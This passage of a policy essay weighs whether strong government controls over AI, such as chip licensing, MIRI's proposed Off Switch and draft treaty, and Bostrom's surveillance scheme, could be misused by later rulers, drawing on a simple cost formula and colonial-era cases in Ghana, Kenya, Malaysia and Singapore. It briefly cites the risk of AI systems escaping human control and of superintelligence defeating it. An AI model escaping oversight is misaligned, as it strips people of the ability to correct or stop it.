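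The example also suggests that controllers who expect to stay in office have little reason to accept limits, and they are the people the public most needs protection from. Limits are easiest to get when an election is close, or before anyone knows who will run the new agency. The main proposals of 2026 fit this theory, because they came from outside the government: a company in a legal fight with the Pentagon, a liberal think tank during a Republican presidency, and a former official on his way to an AI company. The administration kept its own framework secret.

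Governments that fear losing office do not always limit their successors. Moe's argument seems to imply that any government unsure of keeping power will do so, but the formal model in de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2002) gives a narrower result. If two parties regularly take turns in office and each locks in its own policies, both suffer, because each returns to find rival policies it cannot change. They can do better if neither locks in its policies and each retaliates when the other does. A party that rarely wins has less to fear from retaliation, so it locks in what it can while in office. If the same reasoning applies to powers over AI, parties that alternate might rely on unwritten restraint, which would last only as long as both expected to return.

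Those losing power sometimes cannot limit their successors. When Biden's officials issued their worldwide chip-licensing plan in January 2025, they knew Trump would succeed them, yet they extended the licensing system without putting new limits on whoever controlled it. They may have trusted the system. But they also had no good way to bind Trump, since one administration can undo another's rules and only Congress could have changed the statute.

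Congress has since lost one of its best-known devices. From 1935, the courts let it protect members of independent commissions from dismissal without good cause, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without good cause. The court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI commission would lack.

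Congress can still set procedures, require a quorum before a commission acts, or require a supermajority so that at least one member from the other party has to agree. Each of these slows an agency down, and a quorum would also let a president who disliked a safety rule stop its enforcement by dismissing enough commissioners. Ball has proposed private auditors as a way around the ruling. Elected officials would decide how safe is safe enough, and technical bodies would work out how to measure it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, expects that a government denied independent regulators will regulate anyway, through regulators the president controls.

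### Would a limited power still work?

Moe thought these defences did real damage. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote, because the people who design it have other aims. Builders who fear their successors load an agency with rules that also hinder its supporters. Opponents strong enough to demand a compromise then add provisions meant to make the agency fail. When Congress created a workplace safety regulator in 1970, it had the Labor Department set and enforce standards, placed research in another department, and set up a separate commission to hear employers' appeals.

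The same thing happens under very different governments. In Zambia, a one-party state in the 1980s, the designers of new wildlife programmes tried to shield them from party officials who handed out game as patronage. They succeeded, but partly at the expense of conservation, the programmes' intended purpose.

An AI regulator could fail in the same way. A dangerous model can spread within hours of its release, and if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can recall it. An agency that first has to commission a report, invite comments and win a lawsuit would act too late. Opponents of regulation could vote for all of these requirements while describing them as protections against abuse.

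Supporters of limited powers can reply that some limits slow an agency less than others. An agency can block a model today, publish its reasons tomorrow and defend them in court next month. Temporary orders work this way, as do police arrests in many countries. Some limits should also make the agency better at its job. With a published standard, developers know what to fix before they ask for approval, and the lack of one was Ball's main complaint about the existing system.

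This reply does not work for every limit. Requiring the agency to act only on an outside evaluator's findings would stop a president from inventing a danger to punish a company, but it would also stop the agency's experts from acting on a danger the evaluator missed. Congress could let them act on their own judgement for 30 days, which might be long enough to prevent a disaster. But a hostile successor could use the same 30 days to keep a rival's model off the market in the month before an election.

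## The case that weak controls are worse, and where the three views part

People in the third group accept that a later ruler may misuse strong controls on AI, but they think going without the controls would be worse. They have two reasons, and someone can believe either without the other. The first is that uncontrolled AI could do more damage than a bad ruler who had the controls. The second is that a government with no formal power over AI will improvise one in a crisis, with fewer limits than a planned power would have had.

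### Inventions that civilisation might not survive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

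Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

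Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 8,000 bombers today. Punishment would not deter people who didn't care about being caught, so governments would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software checking the recordings and officers ready to respond. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

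AI could be dangerous in a different way. Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Few developers could take part, so governments might stop the race by watching a small number of data centres. If dangerous AI ever ran on home computers, the problem would be much more like the glass-and-battery bomb.

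Bostrom also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

He acknowledges that surveillance could protect a later despot from rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a regime that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls the switched-off system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on.

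Bostrom has several answers to this danger. The system could require permission from several independent parties and show each official only the information needed for a decision. A well-meant project begun in a calm period might also prevent a worse one begun in a panic, so building the system could lower the risk of totalitarianism. Even if it raised the risk, the protection might still be worth it. Bostrom gives no verdict on the overall balance and says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, which he considers well known. He therefore gives a reason for stronger controls but does not recommend them.

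### What an off switch for AI would control

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend that governments create an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build it now and decide later whether to use it for a "Halt", a worldwide ban on frontier development that might last decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. They think that if developers build superintelligence soon, humanity will by default lose control of it and probably die out.

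The Off Switch would cover far more than export licences do. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners used them for. They might have to restrict running finished models as well as training new ones. They would protect model weights from theft, stop developers from publishing dangerous models, and perhaps restrict the publication of better training methods, as they do with some nuclear research. Barnett and Scher also ask how governments could ensure that experts were not working on forbidden projects. Much of this is still at the stage of research questions.

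Six months later, MIRI published a draft treaty with specific thresholds, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

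Biden's reporting threshold affected almost nobody except large companies. It was 10,000 times higher than the treaty's threshold for requiring approval. A limit of half a million dollars' worth of chips would also affect university laboratories and fairly small firms, so a successor would inherit records on many more people.

The treaty would also restrict research, partly to keep the controls on chips from expanding. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong. They would rather ban the research that makes such monitoring necessary, since they say only thousands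 or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. That would spare most people from monitoring, but a later ruler would inherit an office that decides what scientists may study, and could use it for censorship.

### Is the danger from AI worse than the danger from its controllers?

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, in four possible futures. They rate it as medium under both their own plan and continued light regulation, and high under an American race to dominate the world through AI. Their case against light regulation therefore depends on other dangers, above all loss of control, which they rate low under their plan and high under light regulation.

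The draft treaty comes with the bolder claim that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk" than the treaty would. Scher and colleagues reason that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a fair point against people who assume that power won't be concentrated if there are no controls. But the argument depends on a company making superintelligence obedient, which MIRI considers unlikely.

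Critics fear that strong controls on AI would do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan made this objection in a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited, and quoted it on the blog Econlib (2008). He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. That figure covers every route to such a government, so it doesn't show how much a treaty on AI would add to the risk. Caplan also thought it unclear whether AI threatened his life more than air travel did. If the danger from AI is that small, no strong control is worth its risks, but it was much easier to believe the danger was that small in 2008 than it is now.

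Some people who take the danger from AI seriously share this worry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) covers AI-assisted bioterrorism and systems that escape control, but it also warns that intense surveillance and reserving AI for a trusted minority could easily become an overcorrection and entrench a totalitarian regime.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more concerned with who gets to speak for humanity, because someone has to decide what counts as a threat to the species and which emergency measures it justifies. They fear that the powerful would use such measures to pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". A treaty run by an executive council whose first members are the United States and China gives other countries some reason to share that fear.

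A misused control could also add to the danger it was meant to reduce. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, points out that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed, and suggests that totalitarian rule creates more of them. His main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist whose father was beaten to death by Red Guards later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is real, a repressive successor could both do harm with a control and undo some of its benefit. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, which might allow narrower controls.

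Some supporters of strong controls answer that any governance is better than none. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which proposes a veto over military uses of research, concedes that governments could use the veto to suppress inconvenient findings, but argues that the alternative is no governance and the "certainty of ongoing militarization". Comparing a possible abuse with a certain harm makes the choice too easy, because for AI both harms are uncertain. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that even this would justify a halt. It might, but only if the halt removed most of that risk without adding a similar risk of permanent tyranny.

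MIRI's better reply is that no single government would hold the Off Switch. Under a treaty with the same duties for everyone, the United States and China would each watch the other for secret projects. That could work well against cheating, since each would have the means and the motive to expose it. It would do much less to protect people from their own governments. China's government would gladly reveal a secret American training run, but would have no particular reason to object if an American president used the chip register to harass a critic.

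Barnett and Scher also want a halt that can survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump abandoned in 2018, because the halt would have to last for decades. But a control that later governments can't easily end would also be hard to end after someone has captured it.

### Powers that governments make up in a hurry

The argument from improvisation doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him of fears within the industry that voluntary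 reviews of new models would turn into a licensing requirement.

Like the version that Trump signed on 2 June, the cancelled draft kept reviews voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that cancelling it would leave officials to get access through back channels, on terms that varied by case. Then, when a model caused a serious cyberattack, a White House under great pressure would improvise a response within days. They expected the choice to be between rules that people could debate now and "indiscriminate and panicked" rules later.

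American history offers some support for this. About ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove people from large areas of the country. The army used it to force out and detain about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, without individual hearings. In 1950 Congress passed a law for future emergencies that allowed detention only after an invasion, a declaration of war or an insurrection in aid of a foreign enemy, and gave each detainee a hearing and an appeal. This planned power was still alarming, but it had limits that the improvised one lacked. No president used the law before Congress repealed it in 1971, so nobody knows whether those limits would have held.

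The main objection is that a formal power may add to the improvised ones without replacing them. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one, and that officials who help choose the "trusted partners" with early access can favor some companies over others. They think the threat of cyberattacks justifies these risks. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, his officials used export law against Anthropic's models anyway. Supporters of formal powers can answer that the order had created no real power and that its review process did not exist yet, but opponents can reply that officials who like improvising will keep doing it.

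A formal power is more likely to replace improvised ones if Congress prohibits the alternatives. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power when it wrote a law on strikes in 1947. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman within two months, and several justices relied on that rejection. An AI statute that set out how the government may block a model, and barred it from using any other law to do so, would give a judge similar grounds to stop a president.

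### The disagreement in one formula

All three groups weigh the same few quantities. Suppose a government is considering one control, and we measure everything in units where a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction counts as 100.

Let *B* be the benefit of the control when it has no limits. A control that removed a 10-percentage-point chance of the catastrophe would have a *B* of 10. Let *q* be the chance of a hostile successor, and *H* the harm that successor could do with the control. If *q* is 0.3 and *H* is 100, the expected harm is 30, and the control appears to do far more harm than good, with a net value of 10 − 30 = −20.

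But a hostile successor could do a share, *c*, of that harm without the control, by using older powers or building new ones. Only the remaining share, 1 − *c*, counts against building the control. If *c* is 0.5, the control adds a harm of 15, and the result is 10 − 15 = −5.

Limits change both sides of the sum. They cost a share *l* of the benefit, because they slow the control down or narrow it. They also prevent a share *d* of the harm that the control would otherwise add. Altogether:

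Net value = *B*(1 − *l*) − *qH*(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

The table keeps *q* at 0.3 and *H* at 100. All the values are illustrations, not estimates.

| Case | *B* | *l* | *c* | *d* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Limits that mostly hold | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +2 |
| No limits, but the successor could do most of the harm anyway | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | +4 |
| Limits, and the successor could do most of the harm anyway | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +5.6 |
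| Much greater danger from AI, no limits | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +35 |
| Much greater danger from AI, with limits | 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +34 |

Opponents of strong controls think that *c* and *d* are both low. They expect that a successor would gain a great deal from the control and could easily remove its limits, which puts their estimate near the −5 in the top row. Supporters of limited controls may agree about *c* but think *d* can be high. With these numbers, the control is worth building only if its limits prevent at least 47% of the added harm.

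The argument from improvisation is a claim that *c* is high. Once *c* passes two thirds, the control is worth building even without limits. The strongest version, which is also Bostrom's point about starting in a calm period, puts *c* above 1. The successor would then do more harm with an improvised control than with the planned one, so the last part of the formula becomes a gain.

People can believe that *c* is high and still want limits. When *c* is 0.8, limits raise the result from 4 to 5.6. Their drawbacks outweigh their benefits only when *c* passes about 0.89, because the control then adds so little harm that limits can prevent hardly any.

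MIRI's argument mostly concerns *B*. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default might set *B* at 50, and then the control is clearly worth building at any value of *c* or *d*. But the same limits now do slightly more harm than good, because they reduce the benefit by a fifth, or 10, and save only 9. This helps explain why people who agree that AI needs strong controls can disagree sharply about court review or expiry dates, since each delay seems far more harmful to someone who thinks the danger is extreme than to someone who thinks it is modest.

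The formula treats *q* as fixed, although Howard's argument that power attracts people who crave it implies that *q* rises with *H*. It also covers only one successor, and the chance that at least one is hostile grows with the number of successors. Both simplifications make controls look better than they are. But the formula also makes controls look worse by omitting that a friendly successor might use them for good in ways their builders never planned.

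People will disagree about *B* for as long as they disagree about how dangerous AI is. History can provide more evidence about *c* and *d*, because the new rulers of former colonies inherited different amounts of coercive machinery and different limits on using it.

The value of *c* probably also varies a lot between controls. It is higher for approval of model releases, which officials have already improvised, than for hardware built into chips to track them. A cautious government should therefore worry more about leaving that hardware behind than about leaving a procedure for reviewing models.

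AI could raise or lower *c*. It would raise *c* if software could watch a population cheaply, as in Bostrom's example of the tags, because a new ruler would have less need of an inherited police force or its files. But it would lower *c* if a ruler inherited control of nearly all the world's advanced chips, a stock that no rival could assemble quickly.

The effect of limits is similarly uncertain. A control that runs on software relies on few people who could refuse an order, which would lower *d*. Hardware could raise *d* again if restricting a chip required digital keys held in several countries. One government could then replace every official at home and still be unable to use the control alone, provided the keyholders abroad had a reason to refuse.

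## How colonial institutions passed to new rulers

Most of Africa's newly independent governments took over the colonial state as it stood. The South African journalist Ruth First found in *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970) that they had kept much of the colonial administration "virtually intact", including its aims and methods. She was writing after military coups had removed many of these governments.

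Colonial administrations reminded First of armies because orders came down from the governor through the provinces to the districts, and the people at the bottom had no say in them. The military influence was direct in Sudan, where martial law was in force from 1899 to 1926, army officers filled most senior posts, and civilian administrators still wore khaki with coloured stripes after independence. An organisation that takes orders only from the top needs little change when someone new takes charge, as Weber had pointed out about bureaucracies in general.

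The handovers differed in ways that matter, though. The boards that bought West Africa's crops, the officials and emergency laws used to govern rural Kenya, and detention without trial in Malaya began with different purposes, and the new rulers wanted them for different reasons.

### The boards that bought West Africa's cocoa

In 1937 the twelve large Western companies that bought cocoa in the Gold Coast, the British colony that became Ghana, agreed to hold down the price and divide the crop by quota. The farmers refused to sell from October until the following April. A British commission blamed the middlemen who carried cocoa from the farms to the coast. When the Second World War cut off part of the market, the British government bought the whole crop to stop the price from collapsing, and after the war officials decided to keep a single buyer.

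*Cocoa in Ghana* (Frankel, 1974) describes the Gold Coast Cocoa Marketing Board, which began work in 1947 as the only legal exporter of cocoa. Before each harvest, the board would announce a price and keep to it even if the world price changed. In good years it would pay farmers less than their cocoa earned and save the difference, and in bad years it would draw on the savings to pay them more than their cocoa earned. Officials presented the scheme as protection for the farmers.

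The board saved as planned but rarely paid anything back. In 1948–49 it raised the price it paid farmers almost to the world level, lost about 1% of its revenue, and then cut the price again. Its managers were supposed to run losses in some years, but they had come to see the board as a business that should make a profit.

Peter Bauer, an economist who disliked state monopolies in general, did not believe that stabilising incomes was the real reason for the boards. In *Origins of the Statutory Export Monopolies of British West Africa*, Bauer (1954) attributed them to a combination of causes. Officials believed that middlemen did nothing useful, a trade association wanted to restrict competition, the wartime controls had created influential jobs, and administrators liked a tidy system. In *West African Trade*, based on research from 1949 to 1952, Bauer (1954) added that nobody had decided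 what the boards were meant to stabilise. A steady price can make farmers' incomes less steady, because incomes fall when the harvest is small and the board keeps the price from rising.

The prices support him about how the board behaved, whatever its founders intended. Export prices in the table are approximate.

| Year or season | Who governed | Paid to farmers, per ton | Export price, per ton | Farmers' share |
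|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | British governor | £75 | £200 | 37% |
| 1948–49 | British governor | £121 | £137 | 88% |
| 1954 | Elected ministers under a British governor | £134 | £395 | 34% |
| 1960–61 | Independent government | £112 | £180 | 62% |

Farmers got little more than a third of the export price in the board's first season, ten years before independence. They got a larger share in 1960–61, but mainly because the world price had fallen by more than half since 1954, and they were receiving less money per ton. The table therefore shows that a colonial government began taking most of cocoa farmers' earnings, but not that independence was good for them.

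At first the board put its surplus into British government bonds, so Gold Coast farmers were lending money to Britain. Later it paid for roads, storage, research and campaigns against crop disease, and officials began to defend it as a way of saving for the cocoa industry. As the colony moved towards independence in 1957, they defended it as a way of saving for the whole country. Each step repurposed the board, and by the time an independent government controlled it, its defenders had mostly stopped citing its original purpose.

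Kwame Nkrumah, who led the elected ministers from 1951 and then the independent state, used the money for his development plans. In August 1954 his government fixed the farmers' price for up to four years, while cocoa was selling abroad for about three times as much. Anger over cocoa money contributed to a failed secessionist movement in Ashanti, one of the main growing regions. The board also owned a company that bought cocoa and lent to farmers. Krobo Edusei, a leading member of Nkrumah's party, had called the company the party's "atomic bomb", and an official inquiry in 1956 found that it had favoured the party's supporters.

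In Nigeria, a commission found in 1962 that the Western Region's marketing board had lent millions of pounds to a company that financed the region's ruling party. The federal government that appointed the commission was that party's rival, so it had a motive to look hard for wrongdoing, but the transfers of money were well documented.

Some defenders of the boards argued that cocoa farmers were much better off than most people in the Gold Coast, so it was fair for them to pay for national development. Others admitted that an open export tax would raise the same money but thought the public would accept a board more easily. That may be true, and it also made the boards attractive to politicians, because a low buying price was less visible to farmers than a tax and looked like an ordinary fact about the cocoa market.

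The political scientist Robert Bates gave a further reason in *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981). A higher crop price helps every farmer, including opposition voters, while a government can reserve cheap fertiliser, loans and jobs for its supporters. A government that wants to stay in power therefore does better to keep the price low and return some of the money to those supporters. His *Political Legacies* (2015) describes how rural backers of the ruling party in Côte d'Ivoire moved to the capital, where some took seats on the boards of state companies.

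The soldiers who overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 kept his cocoa board. The governments after him raised the price paid to farmers in every year but one up to 1974, partly to please the cocoa regions, but that price stayed well below the world price. By then, Frankel reports, nobody expected the board to be abolished. Cocoa production declined for a long time before reforms gave farmers a better share, and even then the state kept control of exports.

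### Kenya's district officers and emergency laws

The provincial administration in British Kenya, which dated from 1900, was a chain of appointed officials that ran from the governor through provincial commissioners to district commissioners. By the late 1950s these officials collected taxes, supervised local courts and elections, commanded their own force (the Tribal Police) and decided who could hold a public meeting.

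This administration grew during the war against Mau Mau, an uprising that began in 1952, mostly among Kikuyu people who had lost land. Branch and Cheeseman (2006), in *The Politics of Control in Kenya*, report that the number of administrative officer posts rose from 184 in 1951 to 370 in 1962. The governor declared an emergency and gave the officers powers to detain people without evidence, fine whole communities and impose curfews as a precaution. The government detained perhaps 150,000 people without trial, and special courts with reduced rights of appeal sentenced well over a thousand people to death.

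After guards at Kenya's Hola camp killed eleven detainees in March 1959, the British government wanted to end the emergency, but officials in Nairobi wanted to keep most of its powers and wrote them into ordinary law. The Laws of Kenya record that the *Preservation of Public Security Act* received assent on 8 January 1960, four days before the emergency formally ended. Tom Mboya, one of the first elected African members of the colony's legislature, said Africans would not be fooled by an end to the emergency that left its oppressive laws in place.

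In August 1961 the governor released Jomo Kenyatta, the nationalist leader, after nearly nine years in prison and restriction. Kenyatta took over the Kenya African National Union (KANU), Mboya's party, which was widely expected to form the next government. The party's objections to the security law faded quickly. By 1963 it was arguing for strong emergency powers, while the smaller parties that expected to be in opposition wanted limits on them.

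Britain could still have repealed the law. Officials in London generally didn't want former colonies to inherit emergency legislation that nobody there had voted for. But they thought there was too little time before the last constitutional conference, and the law was already in use against Somali separatists in the north. The new ministers also wanted the law, and Eric Griffith-Jones, a senior official in Nairobi, thought it would be pedantic to repeal it and make Kenyatta's government pass it again.

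Something similar happened to the Tribal Police, except that here a few departing British officers wanted change and suggested turning the whole administration into accountable local government. John Michuki, the new African district commissioner in Nyeri, argued strongly for keeping the force. In November 1963 Oginga Odinga, then minister for home affairs, blocked any attempt to disband it or move it out of central control. He also kept the power to appoint chiefs with the central government. Branch and Cheeseman say that both decisions broke the independence constitution, which had divided power among the regions.

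The African officers had their own reasons to defend the administration. The British had recruited heavily among "loyalists", people who had sided with them against Mau Mau, and had given them land titles and government jobs. With thousands of former detainees back home, these officers could reasonably fear losing the institution that protected them. First's description of Africa's new rulers as largely "hand-picked heirs" fits these officers well, but it fits Kenyatta and Odinga less well, since the British had imprisoned Kenyatta and distrusted Odinga.

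Within two weeks of independence in December 1963, Kenya's government used its inherited powers to declare an emergency in the north-east. It cleared people from a five-mile strip along the Somali border and allowed detention without trial for up to 28 days. In 1965 a member of parliament proposed forcing all Somalis there into guarded villages, as the "Imperialist Government" had done to the Kikuyu, and his motion passed. The emergency officially lasted until 1991.

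In 1966 Odinga broke with Kenyatta and founded an opposition party, the Kenya People's Union, which wanted free land for the poor. District officers refused permits for its rallies, and in 1968 they used technicalities to disqualify every candidate it put up in local elections. Kenyatta began detaining its members under the security law in August 1966, and in October 1969 he detained Odinga. Six years earlier, Odinga had prevented the break-up of the district administration and police that now served Kenyatta.

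Parliament had made detention easier with a constitutional amendment that it passed in less than four hours. During the debate in June 1966, Martin Shikuku warned his colleagues that if power ever changed hands, they would be subject to these laws. James Gichuru, a senior minister, answered that the law covered only the current president and that a later president would have to bring it back to parliament. Shikuku still voted for the amendment. The Act simply gives its powers to "the President", and Kenyatta used them to detain Shikuku in 1975.

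Daniel arap Moi succeeded Kenyatta in 1978. In 1963 he had been in the opposition to KANU, and some of his colleagues had feared this kind of central power. At first he released political detainees, but *Human Rights Abuse in Kenya Under Daniel Arap Moi, 1978-2001* (Adar and Munyae 2001) describes how parliament later restored the detention laws on his orders. Human Rights Watch (1992) reports that police arrested Shikuku and other opposition leaders around a banned rally in November 1991 and charged them under the Public Order Act. That act had come into force under a British governor in June 1950 (Laws of Kenya, *Public Order Act*, 1950). Moi then relied on the district officers to help him win the elections of 1992 and 1997.

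In November 1997, Parliament removed the power of detention from the 1960 law. The rest is still in force and lets the president impose curfews, censor publications, ban meetings and take over property, subject to the constitution. The 1960 law can also do some good, as when President Mwai Kibaki used it to deal with a drought in 2011. The Katiba Institute's *Do we need a state of emergency and what does it mean?* notes that it remains Kenya's main law for extraordinary powers, although the word "emergency" has not appeared in it since 1966.

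### Detention without trial in Malaya and Singapore

In June 1948 the British declared an emergency in Malaya after communist fighters killed three European planters. Emergency regulations let the government detain people without trial, and by independence it had held about 34,000 for more than 28 days. It also moved around half a million people, mostly ethnic Chinese, into fenced villages to cut off the fighters' food.

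Malaya became independent in 1957 with the fighting nearly over. The new government ended the emergency on 31 July 1960. The Internal Security Act came into force the next day and allowed a minister to detain someone for two years at a time, with no limit on renewals. Malaya's elected government thus turned temporary powers into permanent law in the same year that Kenya's colonial government did.

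Hugh Hickling, the British lawyer who drafted the Malayan Act, wrote almost thirty years later that he hadn't imagined anyone using it against political opponents and peaceful activists. He had linked the power to a constitutional clause on organised subversion. Tunku Abdul Rahman, the first prime minister, recalled that his cabinet had promised parliament never to use the Act against lawful opposition. The promise was weak because Tunku's successors had not made it, and the minister largely decided who counted as a subversive.

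In October 1987 Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad's government used Malaysia's Internal Security Act to detain more than a hundred people, including the opposition leader, church workers and environmental campaigners. Anwar Ibrahim, then a member of Mahathir's cabinet, had spent nearly two years in detention under the Act in the 1970s as a student leader. The police detained him under it again in 1998, shortly after Mahathir dismissed him as deputy prime minister.

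Lee Kuan Yew attacked Singapore's emergency regulations in 1955, when he was in opposition and Singapore was a British colony separate from Malaya. He became prime minister in 1959 and kept similar powers. In February 1963, seven months before a general election, the police detained more than a hundred people, including leaders of the main opposition party. Britain, Singapore and Malaya all had seats on the security council that made the decision, so the colonial ruler and its successor acted together. Historians still argue about how many of the detainees were communists. When Singapore joined the new federation of Malaysia later that year, it came under Malaya's Internal Security Act, which it kept when it left in 1965. Singapore used these powers to hold Chia Thye Poh, an opposition politician, from 1966 to 1989 without charging him.

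In December 1988 Singapore's highest court ruled that courts could examine whether the government had real grounds for a detention. Within two months parliament amended the constitution and the Internal Security Act so that courts could check only whether officials had followed the procedure. Malaysia restricted its courts in much the same way.

Malaysia repealed the Act in 2012. Its replacement allows the police to hold security suspects for up to 28 days, and forbids arrests made solely for political beliefs or activity. But Malaysia soon brought back detention without trial for up to two years, first for suspected gang members by amending an older crime law, and then for terrorism suspects in 2015. Singapore still has the original Act. Lee Hsien Loong, Lee Kuan Yew's son and later prime minister, said in 1991 that Singapore would seriously consider abolishing it if Malaysia did. But when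 Malaysia announced the repeal in 2011, Singapore's government decided to keep it. In this century it has used the Act mostly against people it suspects of planning terrorism, a use many Singaporeans support.

### Why they kept what they had opposed

Some independence leaders kept colonial laws even after being imprisoned under them. First's explanation is that their complaint had often been narrower than their speeches suggested. She wrote that they had "criticized not so much the system as its incumbents", and after independence they held power themselves. As a Marxist, she was quick to see class interest behind this, and she probably makes the leaders sound more cynical than many of them were. Some also had security reasons for keeping the laws, since Kenyatta faced an armed rebellion in the north and Malaya had been fighting one for twelve years.

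New governments also had very little time. An inherited administration already had staff, files, vehicles, a chain of command and legal authority. The legal authority was probably the easiest of these to replace. Kenya's parliament rewrote the rules on emergency powers in an afternoon, but the British had needed a decade and a war to double the number of administrative posts. A new government that dissolved the provincial administration could not have built another before its first crisis.

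The historian Frederick Cooper, in *Africa Since 1940* (2002), calls both the colonial state and its successor "gatekeeper states", which depended on controlling the point where goods and money crossed the border. Colonial governments found it hard to tax villages or direct what people did there, but nearly everything of value to the outside world passed through a few ports. This let governments collect duties and decide who got a licence to trade. Cocoa was well suited to this kind of control because it was worth little until it reached a foreign buyer.

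Cooper thinks the gate mattered even more after independence. A colonial governor who lost control could call for troops and money from Europe, as Kenya's governor did in 1952. The rulers who followed usually had less support to call on. They fought hard to keep the gate because it let them pay supporters, and if they lost it they had few other ways to make a living in politics. This made Ghana's cocoa board very difficult to give up, since no other source could have raised as much revenue as quickly.

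Kenya's rulers controlled more than the country's economic links with the outside world. Branch and Cheeseman argue that government officers controlled the countryside at least as tightly as the towns, which they think sets Kenya apart from most African states. Revenue alone also doesn't explain why rulers kept detention without trial, since it costs a government money and brings none in. They kept it because they feared what their opponents would do if they could not be detained, and because giving it up would not have stopped a rival from bringing it back.

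New rulers did abolish inherited institutions that served somebody else. British and French officials had governed much of rural Africa through chiefs, who collected taxes and passed on orders. Guinea abolished its chiefs' official powers at the end of 1957, shortly before independence, and Tanganyika did so in 1963. In both countries the chiefs were possible rivals to the ruling party. Kenya's government kept its chiefs, whom it appointed, and soon dismantled the regional governments that could have resisted it. This record contains no evidence that new rulers kept institutions merely out of habit.

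Controls on AI would appeal to later rulers for some of the same reasons. Whoever licenses exports of advanced chips controls a gate of the kind Cooper describes and can charge for licenses, as American officials have begun to do. A new president who dislikes the policy would still have to decide whether to give up that power, and giving it up is much harder than opposing the policy.

The rulers who gave up detention did so under pressure. Kenya's parliament removed it in 1997 as part of a bargain between government and opposition members, after months of protest and a few weeks before a contested election. Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, announced the repeal in 2011, three years after his coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time in decades. Singapore still has the Act, and the same party has governed there since 1959 without ever coming close to losing.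 Three countries are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits Ginsburg's argument that rulers accept limits when they may soon be in opposition. After Najib lost the 2018 election, the new government kept Malaysia's two-year detention laws too, although its members had campaigned against them.

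## Did the inheritance cause what followed?

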